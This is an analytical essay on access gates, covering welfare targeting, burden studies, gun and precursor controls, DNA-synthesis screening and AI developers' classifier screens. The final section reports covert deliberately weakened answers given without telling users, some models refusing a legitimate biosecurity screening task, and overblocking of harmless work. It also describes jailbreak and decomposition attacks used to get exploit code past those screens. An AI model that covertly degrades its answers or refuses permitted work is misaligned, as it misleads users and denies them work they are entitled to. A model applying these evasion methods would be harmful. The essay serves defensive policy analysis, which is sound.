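People excluded by a formula have usually done nothing wrong in the application and may never learn why they failed. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) tested basic proxy means tests, which are formulas meant to identify the poor, in nine African countries. According to Yamin, the tests missed about 72% of the poor on average (the exclusion error rate) and had an average inclusion error rate of about 37%.

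The formula misses many poor families partly because it predicts what a typical household with certain visible assets would consume. A very poor family whose house has the same kind of roof as its neighbours' gets a prediction close to theirs, even if it eats far less. Predictions are therefore closer to the average than real consumption is, which puts many poor families above the eligibility cutoff. Hanna and Olken's calculations avoided this by using a looser cutoff and accepting more inclusion errors.

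Yamin reports that machine learning can predict income more accurately than the usual regression, but that the gains in targeting are often modest and vary between places. In his simulations, he measured how much of the improvement possible with perfect information each method achieved. A standard formula used in the standard way achieved 14.6%, and a more flexible machine learning model used in the same way achieved 20.7%. The standard formula combined with his adjustment for uncertainty achieved 24.5%, so adding the adjustment helped more than switching to the machine learning model.

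A government could also spend its money on reaching more people. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for comparing such investments. The method is to calculate how much good a programme would do under each combination of design choices, such as how accurate its predictions are and how many people it can serve, and then find which change would most improve the current programme. In a simplified model from earlier work, a programme that can serve only a small share of the population gains far more from serving extra people than from slightly better predictions. The best investment varies from one programme to the next, however. In the research the paper reviews, early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting each student's risk, whereas eviction-prevention outreach worked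 much better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

An AI developer has no fixed number of places to fill, but it has limited staff to review doubtful cases. Suppose it can call 50 of the 1,000 legitimate applicants whom the screen flags in the running example. Doubling the calls might clear more of them than making the score slightly more accurate would. This comparison leaves out malicious applicants who deceive the reviewer during a call, a risk that isn't relevant to the welfare models. These error rates also exclude deliberate cheating, such as the bunching of scores below the cutoff in Colombia, which would add to the errors caused by imprecise data.

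### Why hassle helps in some programmes and harms in others

Kleinman (2026) describes the evidence on which people application burdens deter as unresolved. Part of the disagreement comes from treating all burdens as alike. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument works when the burden is time, but Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the same kind of model gives the opposite result when the burden is mental effort.

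In a hypothetical programme that makes applicants queue for three hours, the wait costs someone earning $50 an hour $150 and someone earning $10 an hour $30, so it costs the better-off person more. If the programme uses a complicated form instead, the better-off person finishes it in one hour, at a cost of $50. The poorer person has little schooling and needs ten hours, at a cost of $100. The form therefore costs more for the person the programme is trying to reach.

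Applying for the Indonesian program mostly took time, much like waiting in a queue. Applying for American disability benefits depends more on completing forms, and some of the conditions that entitle a person to the benefits also make the forms harder to complete. When need and difficulty with paperwork have the same cause, more paperwork will tend to screen out the neediest people.

Whether people apply also depends on how sure they are of qualifying. In Indonesia this helped the programme, because most better-off households correctly expected to fail. It harms a programme when eligible people wrongly expect to fail or don't know that they qualify. Finkelstein describes a study by Anders and Rafkin (2024) of US states that raised the income limit for food aid. For every ten newly eligible people who joined, about nine joined who had already been eligible. The higher limit seems to have made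 more people aware of the programme. Equitable Growth reports that many Virginia families enrolled in one programme don't claim others for which they almost certainly qualify.

Even a small doubt about qualifying for aid can deter people from applying. The University of Michigan ran a trial with high-achieving students from low-income families, about 90% of whom would typically have received free tuition if admitted. According to Finkelstein, 35% of students applied when the university did nothing special, 43% when told that free tuition was available to those who met the income requirements, and 63% when guaranteed free tuition. Only the guarantee had a detectable effect on how many enrolled. It also left students with less to prove about their finances, but nearly all enrolled students filled in the standard financial aid form anyway, so the certainty probably mattered more.

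Who faces the burden also matters. Wu and Meyer use their distinction between joining and renewing to reconcile two studies of food aid. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that the burden of applying mostly put off less needy people, whereas Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found that the burden of renewing mostly put off needier people.

Whether people are applying or renewing can't be the whole explanation, because the office closures affected first-time applicants and still deterred people who qualified. Kleinman also studied people joining a programme, after some US states simplified food-aid enrolment for elderly people who already received disability or old-age support for the poor. Take-up rose by 3.75 percentage points, or about 18%, and the increase seems to have been larger among those more likely to go short of food. These people had already passed a strict test of income and assets,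 so few of them were the better-off applicants an ordeal is supposed to deter. In that respect they were more like people renewing their benefits than like the general public.

A further hurdle therefore seems most likely to help when many of the people facing it don't need the benefit and know they will probably fail, and when the burden is no harder on those who do need it. It does the most harm when earlier steps have already removed the casual applicants.

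### Legitimate AI users who are hard to document

None of these studies is about AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The closest match to Deshpande and Li's medium group would be legitimate users who struggle to prove they are legitimate, such as an independent security researcher, a small charity's only technician or a biologist between university posts. They may need a restricted capability as much as anyone at a large firm, but they have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

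In the running example, suppose 5% of legitimate users, about 5,000 people, are in this position. Finding other evidence costs each of them $400 in time, while the identity check costs everyone else $20. If they value access as other users do, about 1,000 of them give up. The group's total cost is about $1.8 million, compared with about $1.9 million for the other 95% of users. If the developer insisted on an employer's letter, all 5,000 would lose access, worth about $5 million in total.

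Excluding applicants who lack documents would improve safety only if they were more dangerous than applicants who have them. Some anonymous applicants may be, but an attacker with a stolen identity or a government's support may have excellent documents. The welfare studies measured need, which isn't evidence of how dangerous an applicant is.

Several of the failures in Indiana have simple remedies. A developer can tell applicants which document is missing and leave the application open until they send it. This needn't help attackers much, because naming a missing document doesn't reveal how the developer scores applicants. The developer can also offer help by phone, since people who had used the closed offices seem to have missed the help they got there more than the shorter drive.

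Repeated applications are another avoidable burden. Cholli and Wu (2026) found in *Multiple Program Participation in the Safety Net* that half of recipients in the US safety net are enrolled in two or more programmes, each of which may require its own proof. For access to AI, someone who has passed one developer's identity check could reuse the result with another developer or for a different tier. But if developers shared a check, one wrongful refusal could shut a person out everywhere unless there was a way to appeal.

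A developer could create a natural experiment by introducing a new requirement in some countries a few months before others, then checking whether applications from small organisations fell further than those from large ones. It could also ask a sample of people who had abandoned the form why they stopped, and offer to finish the process with them by phone. If most of them then passed every check, the form would be deterring qualified applicants, as the Social Security office closures did.

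## Evidence from gates on guns, pathogens, synthetic DNA and air travel

Unlike the welfare programmes, gates on guns, drug ingredients, pathogens, synthetic DNA and aircraft apply to at least some people who intend harm. Most of these gates combine several of the possible effects of an access gate.

| Gate | What it predicts from | What discourages people | What it verifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
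| Handgun waiting period | Nothing by itself | A delay of several days | Nothing by itself, but police get time to look into the buyer |
| Permit to buy a handgun | Criminal and other records | A trip to the police, a wait | Identity, sometimes with fingerprints |
| Controls on cold medicine | Amount already bought | Inconvenience, a signed record | Photo identification |
| Clearance to handle pathogens | A fixed list of disqualifying facts | Paperwork, slow registration of laboratories | Identity and workplace |
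| DNA customer screening | The sequence ordered, sanctions lists | Questions about flagged orders | Identity, employer, reason for the order |
| Trusted-traveller scheme | Criminal and security records | A fee and an appointment | Identity, with fingerprints |

The best evidence again comes from places that changed their rules at different times. But even good studies of these changes usually measure the combined effect of several requirements and can't isolate the effect of any one.

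### Handgun waiting periods

A waiting period is a required delay between paying for a gun and taking it home. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six US states and the District of Columbia had one for all gun purchases in January 2024, and four more states had one for certain types of gun. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. They are meant to let anger or despair pass, and to give police time to spot a *straw purchaser*, someone who buys a gun for a person who isn't allowed to have one.

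Delaying access to a gun could plausibly prevent suicides. Many suicidal crises are short, and *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that attempts with a gun are far more often fatal than other attempts. Someone who can't get a gun during a crisis is therefore more likely to survive it.

The best-known estimate of the effect of waiting periods for gun purchases comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), who compared states as they adopted or dropped these laws between 1970 and 2014. They linked the laws to about 17% fewer gun homicides and 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes the suicide result as 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in the average state. Part of the evidence is unusually good because in 1994 a federal law imposed a waiting period on many states that hadn't chosen one.

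Later work found smaller effects. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a 2024 analysis of six kinds of state gun law, estimated the laws' effects from the fifth year after they began. Its central estimates were that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 2% and gun homicides by 1%. The 95% interval for suicides ran from a 9% fall to a 6% rise, which includes the lower end of the earlier estimate. The interval for homicides ran from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the earlier estimate of a 17% fall.

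Few states change these laws, so the disagreement is hard to settle. For Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait, for instance, *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* had only eight suitable comparison states. The same paper cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of an effect on gun suicide. A modest effect on suicide therefore seems likely, but an effect on homicide is much more doubtful.

That pattern makes sense if delay mainly stops impulsive acts, because someone who has planned a killing for a month can buy the gun early enough to allow for the waiting period.

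In the running example, a two-week wait would take away about 4% of every user's first year of access. Legitimate users would lose about $3.8 million in total. Each malicious user would lose about $1,900 of a $50,000 prize and would still apply. Since everyone loses the same share of the value of access, the wait doesn't screen out those who value it less. It would stop only those whose wish to do harm faded within two weeks, such as an employee furious about being fired.

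Some legitimate users would also lose far more than 4%. A hospital under cyberattack needs help that day, and access two weeks later may be almost useless to it.

### Permits to buy a handgun

US federal law screens gun buyers mostly by predicting risk from records. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, a buyer fills in a form at a licensed dealer, who asks the FBI to search its databases. The search normally takes minutes, but if the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale goes ahead by default. Federal law doesn't require a check for sales between private individuals, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require one for most private handgun sales.

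The 2024 analysis found no sign that state background-check laws reduced gun homicides. It estimated a 7% rise, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 23% rise. This doesn't show that checks cause homicides, but it gives little support to the idea that searching records is enough.

Some states also require buyers to get a permit from the police before buying a handgun from anyone. Connecticut has required one since 1995. Applicants there go to the police in person, give fingerprints and take a safety course. Missouri made buyers apply in person to the local sheriff until it repealed the requirement in 2007.

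Researchers often study a change in a single state with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other states whose past deaths match those of the state that changed its law. If the two then diverge, the law may be the reason. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, describes an estimate that gun homicides in Connecticut were 40% lower than they would have been without the permit law. A difference-in-differences analysis gave a smaller reduction. Webster and colleagues (2014) linked Missouri's repeal of its permit law to a rise in gun homicides of about 23%.

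The two states changed their laws in opposite directions and deaths moved as expected both times, which strengthens the evidence. But two states are a small sample, and the comparisons have flaws. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws With Adolescent and Young Adult* compared suicides in Missouri after the repeal with those in a mixture of up to 11 other states. From 2006, the year before the repeal, suicides without guns among young adults were already higher in Missouri than in the mixture, so something other than the permit law was probably pushing up suicides there.

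*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* compared many states over time and found that permit laws were associated with fewer gun homicides. It also notes that the causation could run the other way, because states where gun homicide is already low or falling may be more willing to pass a permit law.

If permits do work better than a records search alone, it could be because fingerprints make a false identity harder to use, because the trip and the wait discourage impulsive buyers, or because a straw purchaser has to face the police in person. The studies don't show which of these matter. They give some support to checks that applicants have to attend under their own names, but almost none to a silent search of a list.

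The most reliable result in the 2024 analysis was for laws that hold gun owners responsible for keeping their guns away from children. These laws reduced total gun deaths by an estimated 6%, with a 98% probability that the true effect was a reduction. They address access to guns that someone else bought, and AI developers face a similar problem when a thief takes over an approved user's account. The thief doesn't have to pass the gate, so requiring users to secure their accounts might do as much good as adding another question to the form.

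### Drug ingredients and the move to other suppliers

People can make methamphetamine from pseudoephedrine, a common ingredient in cold medicine. Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022) explains that Americans had been able to buy pseudoephedrine without a prescription since 1976. In the mid-2000s, states and then the federal government made buyers ask for it at the counter, show identification and sign a log, and limited how much each person could buy. This gate resembles one on a restricted AI capability because nearly every customer is legitimate, but a few intend to misuse the product.

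Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, estimated that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people consumed less of the drug. Their design is stronger than those of the Connecticut and Missouri studies because it compares many states that introduced the laws at different times.

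The most likely explanation is that users bought from other suppliers. Home laboratories were never the only source, and large producers in Mexico didn't buy their ingredients from American pharmacies. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills*, an opinion piece, cites a US government assessment that Mexican cartels had become the main suppliers and that the drug was at its purest and cheapest since 2005. When Mexico restricted imports of the ingredients in 2008 and 2009, home production in the United States partly recovered. Some American producers got around the purchase limits by paying groups of people to each buy small amounts.

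Closing the laboratories still helped, since they caused fires and left toxic waste in people's homes. But a count of laboratories alone would have greatly overstated how much the laws reduced drug use. A developer could likewise overstate the benefit of its screening by counting the attackers it turned away without finding out where they went.

In an earlier operation, in 1995, the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients to large methamphetamine producers, who at first had no other supplier. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people arrested fell by 55%. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially. The price was back to normal within four months, and most of the other effects had faded within eighteen months.

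*Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* reviews this research and concludes that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Producers then adapted, while people with colds continued to be inconvenienced, and this accumulated inconvenience may have cancelled out much of the early gain.

Suppose a gate prevents $10 million of harm in its first year and half as much each year as the year before, while costing legitimate users $2 million a year. Its annual benefits exceed its costs for three years, but in the fourth it prevents only $1.25 million of harm. If nobody removes it, its total costs catch up with its total benefits after about ten years. A developer could avoid this by setting a date to review each restriction and lifting it once similar capabilities are freely available elsewhere.

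Substitution also changes the value of the identity check in the running example, which cost legitimate users about $2 million and kept out 15 malicious users. Suppose each of the 15 would have caused $1 million of harm with the restricted model. The check prevents $15 million of harm if they have no alternative, but only $3 million if each can cause $800,000 of harm with another company's unrestricted model. If the alternative lets each of them cause more than about $870,000 of harm, the check costs more than it saves.

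### Security checks on people who handle pathogens

In the United States, only registered laboratories may hold certain dangerous organisms and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox. Each worker needs individual approval. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) traces this requirement to a law Congress passed in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

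The individual check is a *security risk assessment*, in which the FBI electronically searches records for specific facts that disqualify someone under the law. This leaves little room for judgement. Approval lasts three years.

According to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, 8,902 people have current approval. The programme granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals that year and refused 18 people, or one refusal for every 234 approvals. Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of a serious crime, one was under indictment for such a crime, three used illegal drugs, and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. Four appealed and none succeeded. The programme refused 17 people in 2023, and between 10 and 30 in every year since 2015.

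None of the 18 reasons was evidence that the person planned an attack. The assessment may have kept out somebody dangerous by luck, since a criminal record is weakly related to future crime, but it mainly tests eligibility. It would not stop a scientist with a clean record. The FBI concluded that such a scientist, a researcher at an Army laboratory who died before any trial, sent the anthrax letters.

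The low refusal rate could mean that the gate does almost nothing or that it deters nearly everyone who would fail. Anyone can read the list of disqualifying facts in advance, so people who know they would fail have little reason to apply, and nobody counts how many stay away for that reason. In Indonesia, researchers could measure this kind of self-selection because they had surveyed households before registration opened. There is no equivalent survey of people who might want to work with anthrax.

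The safety record doesn't settle the question either. Since the programme began in 2003, no illness or death among the general public has been reported from work in registered laboratories. But if malicious people were as common among approved workers as in the running example, there would be only about two of them, and they might easily do no harm for twenty years regardless of the FBI's checks.

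Much of the programme's protection probably comes from the laboratory setting rather than the records search. An attacker has to get a job at one of 230 registered institutions and work among colleagues who understand the organisms. The institutions bear most of the burden. Of the 15 applications for new registrations that the programme considered in 2024, 12 had been pending from earlier years, and one approved that year dated from 2019. Such a slow approval process would not suit software that developers replace every few months.

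Officials continue checking after they grant access. In 2024 they carried out 196 inspections and told the FBI about 14 security matters. Eight of these were missing samples that resulted from poor record-keeping, and another was a suspicious email. Most of the alarms had innocent explanations, even though they involved people who handle anthrax, as the low base rate of misuse would suggest.

### Customer screening by DNA companies

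Companies that make DNA to order run the gate most like the ones AI developers need. Their customers are mostly scientists, they sell to strangers around the world, and a few of the sequences they could make would help someone build a dangerous pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on a tiered approach, in which the company verifies every customer's identity. If software detects a *sequence of concern*, one that could contribute to a dangerous biological agent, the company also checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

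What a customer orders therefore determines how much they have to prove. Someone who orders a harmless gene may not notice the screening, while a virologist may have to send evidence of a grant or a biosafety approval.

Checking customers only when the software flags their orders saves a lot of money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that customer checks cost £73 per flagged order, but £0.95 per order when averaged over all gene-length orders. Sequence checks cost £0.53 and £0.10 on the same two measures. If nearly all the customer checks were for flagged orders, the customer-check figures would imply that about 1 order in 77 needs one. Doing the full customer check on every order would cost about 77 times as much.

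Most of the expense of screening synthetic DNA orders is skilled labour. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many people who commented on US guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) also describes the screening software as fairly cheap and human review as more expensive.

Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of this work. They gave five language models and two human experts the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with an invented order. The screeners had to confirm where the customer worked, what kind of institution it was and who owned the email address. They also had to search sanctions lists and find related research. The best model correctly decided whether to raise a flag 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the experts. Screening each customer cost $1.18 with AI and $14.04 without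 it, including a human's final decision.

At those prices, screening all 100,000 people in the running example would cost $118,000 with AI or $1.4 million without it. The accuracy figures are less useful for judging security. The sample was small, and the person who marked the answers knew which ones came from a model. More importantly, the profiles belonged to real people, so the test didn't show whether a model or an expert would notice an impostor using a real scientist's name. The test also excluded several leading models because they often refused the task, citing biosecurity.

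The bigger weakness is inconsistency. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) contacted 56 DNA companies and related organisations in 2023, and 18 took part. No two seemed to screen in exactly the same way. Only seven regularly or randomly evaluated their own procedures, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. Fourteen of the 18 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily agree to screen, so those that didn't take part may well do less. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that US guidance left each company to decide when a customer was legitimate enough. Past episodes have confirmed that people can get around the safeguards, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

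Inconsistent screening matters because customers can choose which company to use. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reported the consortium's estimate that its members represented about 80% of the global industry. If four in five companies screened, an attacker who picked one at random would face screening 80% of the time, but an attacker who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid it entirely. Substitution in the drug trade poses the same problem, though here switching to an unscreened supplier may only require visiting another website.

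*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of DNA suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Attackers shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers are lax, and legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. Hiding which suppliers are lax helps only while some suppliers don't screen, and a determined group might find those suppliers by trying several.

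### The rules on DNA screening in 2026

Governments are starting to replace voluntary screening with requirements. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block jobs that the software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

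The older US framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. Under the new policy, the government will verify the screening software and publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Federal testers will also try to get past the screens. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

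The policy exempts private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. An attacker is also unlikely to seek federal funding. For now, the policy mostly adds checks for customers who were already the easiest to trace, though it may push suppliers to screen everyone because running two systems is awkward.

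NTI wants Congress to extend the requirements to all suppliers, and bills are before both chambers. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a similar bill in California but warns that buyers could easily avoid rules that differ between states. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting a federal law. American DNA manufacturers signed it too. A company that screens carefully has a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone, because it competes with companies that don't.

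Screening rules vary outside the United States. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* compares the American approach with Britain's 2024 guidance, which tells suppliers to verify customers on every order and ask them to update their details every 18 months. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act, still a draft in July 2026, would make screening mandatory. Peresson and Stadler (2026) argue in *Closing the implementation gap* that this would help most with smaller suppliers and DNA printing machines. Many countries have no rules, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt the international technical standard published in 2024.

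### Trusted travellers

Under TSA PreCheck, a US Transportation Security Administration scheme, travellers volunteer for a background check and then get lighter screening at the airport. They apply online, give fingerprints at an appointment and pay less than $100 for five years. Frequent flyers save the most time, so they have the most reason to join.

Travellers who don't join the programme, or are wrongly rejected, can still fly after waiting in the ordinary queue. The agency can therefore reject doubtful applicants without doing them much harm. A biologist wrongly refused access to a restricted model, by contrast, may have to abandon a project.

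The danger is that an attacker joins. Suppose officers would catch 50% of attackers if they screened everyone equally. After half the passengers join, officers catch 40% of attackers who are members, because members get a lighter search. They spend the time saved on everyone else and catch 60% of attackers who aren't members. If *q* is the share of attackers who manage to join, officers catch

60% − (20% × *q*)

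of all attackers. At *q* = 10%, that is 58%, an improvement on the original 50%. The scheme makes flying safer as long as fewer than half of attackers can get in.

This depends on what the airport does with the time it saves. If it uses the time to shorten queues, officers still catch only 50% of attackers who aren't members, and every attacker who joins makes security worse. Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette (2012) built a more detailed model in which attackers try to exploit the scheme. They found that the scheme could still improve security, depending on how well the background check worked and how officers used the effort they saved. These results come from models, and attacks on aircraft are too rare for any airport to tell from its own record whether the scheme has made it safer.

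For some years, the agency also gave lighter screening to passengers who hadn't applied, if a computer assessment of their travel data rated them low-risk. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that a convicted felon and former member of a domestic terrorist group had gone through the PreCheck lane because of this assessment. An officer recognised the traveller and told a supervisor, who let the lighter screening go ahead. The traveller had never applied to PreCheck, so had not had the background check that applicants undergo.

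## What AI developers' automated screens have shown in use

AI developers' automated screens, like the computer assessment of air travellers, cover people who haven't applied for anything. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public because it had added automated screens for dangerous requests.

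### How a classifier screens a request

These screens are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read the user's words and the model's answers during a conversation and estimate whether the conversation belongs to a category the developer wants to block. They apply predictive screening to the request instead of the person.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage screen for cybersecurity. A *probe* checks the model's internal calculations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. DNA companies save money in a similar way, by running their full customer check only on flagged orders.

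Anthropic trained the second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added disguised versions and attacks that other AI systems had generated. A developer can produce as many examples of harmful requests as it needs, whereas it may have only a few confirmed malicious users. But invented attacks may differ from real ones.

The developer also has to decide what counts as harmful. IT Brief, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups for the general public.

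When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Legitimate users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and the fallback protects against misuse as long as the weaker model can't help an attacker much. In Anthropic's tests, the cyber classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

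Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Secrecy makes a screen harder to evade, but legitimate users can't contest a mistake they don't know about, and they may rely on a weakened answer.

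### Why developers block requests they expect to be harmless

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a *safety margin* and says the margin for Fable 5 is much larger than in any earlier launch.

The threshold formula shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose refusing a harmless request costs the user $10, and answering a harmful one causes $1 million of harm. The developer should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. If a fallback reduces the user's loss to $2 and prevents the same harm, the threshold drops to about 1 in 500,000, which justifies a wider margin.

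The margin also limits the damage from a *jailbreak*, a way of wording or arranging requests to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow set of requests. If those requests lie within the margin, the answers the attacker gets are probably harmless.

Anthropic puts the first widely discussed jailbreak of Fable 5 in this group. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested less capable models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every one tested could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker little new.

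Although Anthropic considered the Amazon technique a minor problem, it retrained the classifier to block it while Fable 5 was suspended in June. The new version blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If a developer responds to every reported jailbreak in this way, the margin could keep growing.

### Changes between June and September 2026

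Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on those rules. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change for cybersecurity.

| Date | Change | Effect on users | Still blocked |
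| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Almost all biology, and many cyber tasks |
| July 1 | Retrained cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged | The Amazon technique, in over 99% of cases |
| August | Rewritten biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session | Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs |

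The August update mainly helped people asking everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and doctors asking clinical ones. Professional biologists still got answers from a weaker model, Opus 5, on much of their work.

The September figure partly reflects a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the new model may look for software vulnerabilities, which the previous screens restricted. It may do this only in source code, the text programmers write, and not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The content of a request is therefore some evidence of who is asking, although anyone can read open-source code.

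Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless defensive coding than Opus 5 does. Anthropic kept a wider margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

### What the percentages leave out

Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions includes both correct and mistaken triggers, and it is an average over all users. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions, and the classifiers fired in all of their sessions but in nobody else's, the average would be 4%. That is within Anthropic's figure, even though these specialists could barely use the model for their work.

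Anthropic has not published a starting number for the 85% fall. Depending on that number, the fall could have left 150 mistaken fallbacks a day or 15,000. Anthropic first described the figure as a fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, and later as a fall in triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second description doesn't cover mistakes in professional research.

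The most important missing figure is the share of harmful requests that get through. An 85% fall in false positives could come from a more accurate classifier, a more permissive one, or both. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not report how often it did.

There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples. This suggests they catch known kinds of request, but real attackers adapt, so Anthropic also runs an automated attacker. It can make up to 400 attempts at a task, is told when the screen blocks it, and can go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up against this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

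Outside testers found few serious failures. In one test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Even if the harmful questions were a random sample of what attackers ask, zero successes in 100 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Before Fable 5 launched, testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

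Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests, as in a decomposition attack, worked better than disguising it. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, but never got a complete one from it alone. In ten sessions, they got useful pieces by asking for things that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes and small utilities. In four of those, they got a working exploit by using a second, weaker model for the crucial steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little.

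A screen that checks one conversation at a time can miss such attacks. Partly for this reason, Anthropic decided to keep records of all use of Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could look for patterns across many requests. Some business customers objected to the loss of privacy, and Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud service.

### Checking for misuse after the answer

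Anthropic also looks for misuse that the blocking classifiers have missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation just after responding. Claude records whether the conversation seems harmful, the kind of harm and how urgently a person should review it.

On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, which would be about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. That might be tolerable if flags only helped decide what people review, but it would interrupt many harmless conversations if each flag blocked an answer.

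The 78% figure is the closest thing to a published detection rate in live use, but it measures agreement with a stronger classifier. If that classifier flagged only half of all harmful conversations, and self-assessment flagged none of the others, the true detection rate would be 39%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that those methods miss some misuse, but it doesn't show how often.

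### Complaints from security researchers and biologists

Security researchers were complaining about screening before Fable 5 came out. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun blocking work on exploits that it had helped with days earlier. Once something in a conversation triggered the screen, it could block even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start again. Their only official remedy was to apply for an exemption, and it was unclear how long approval would take.

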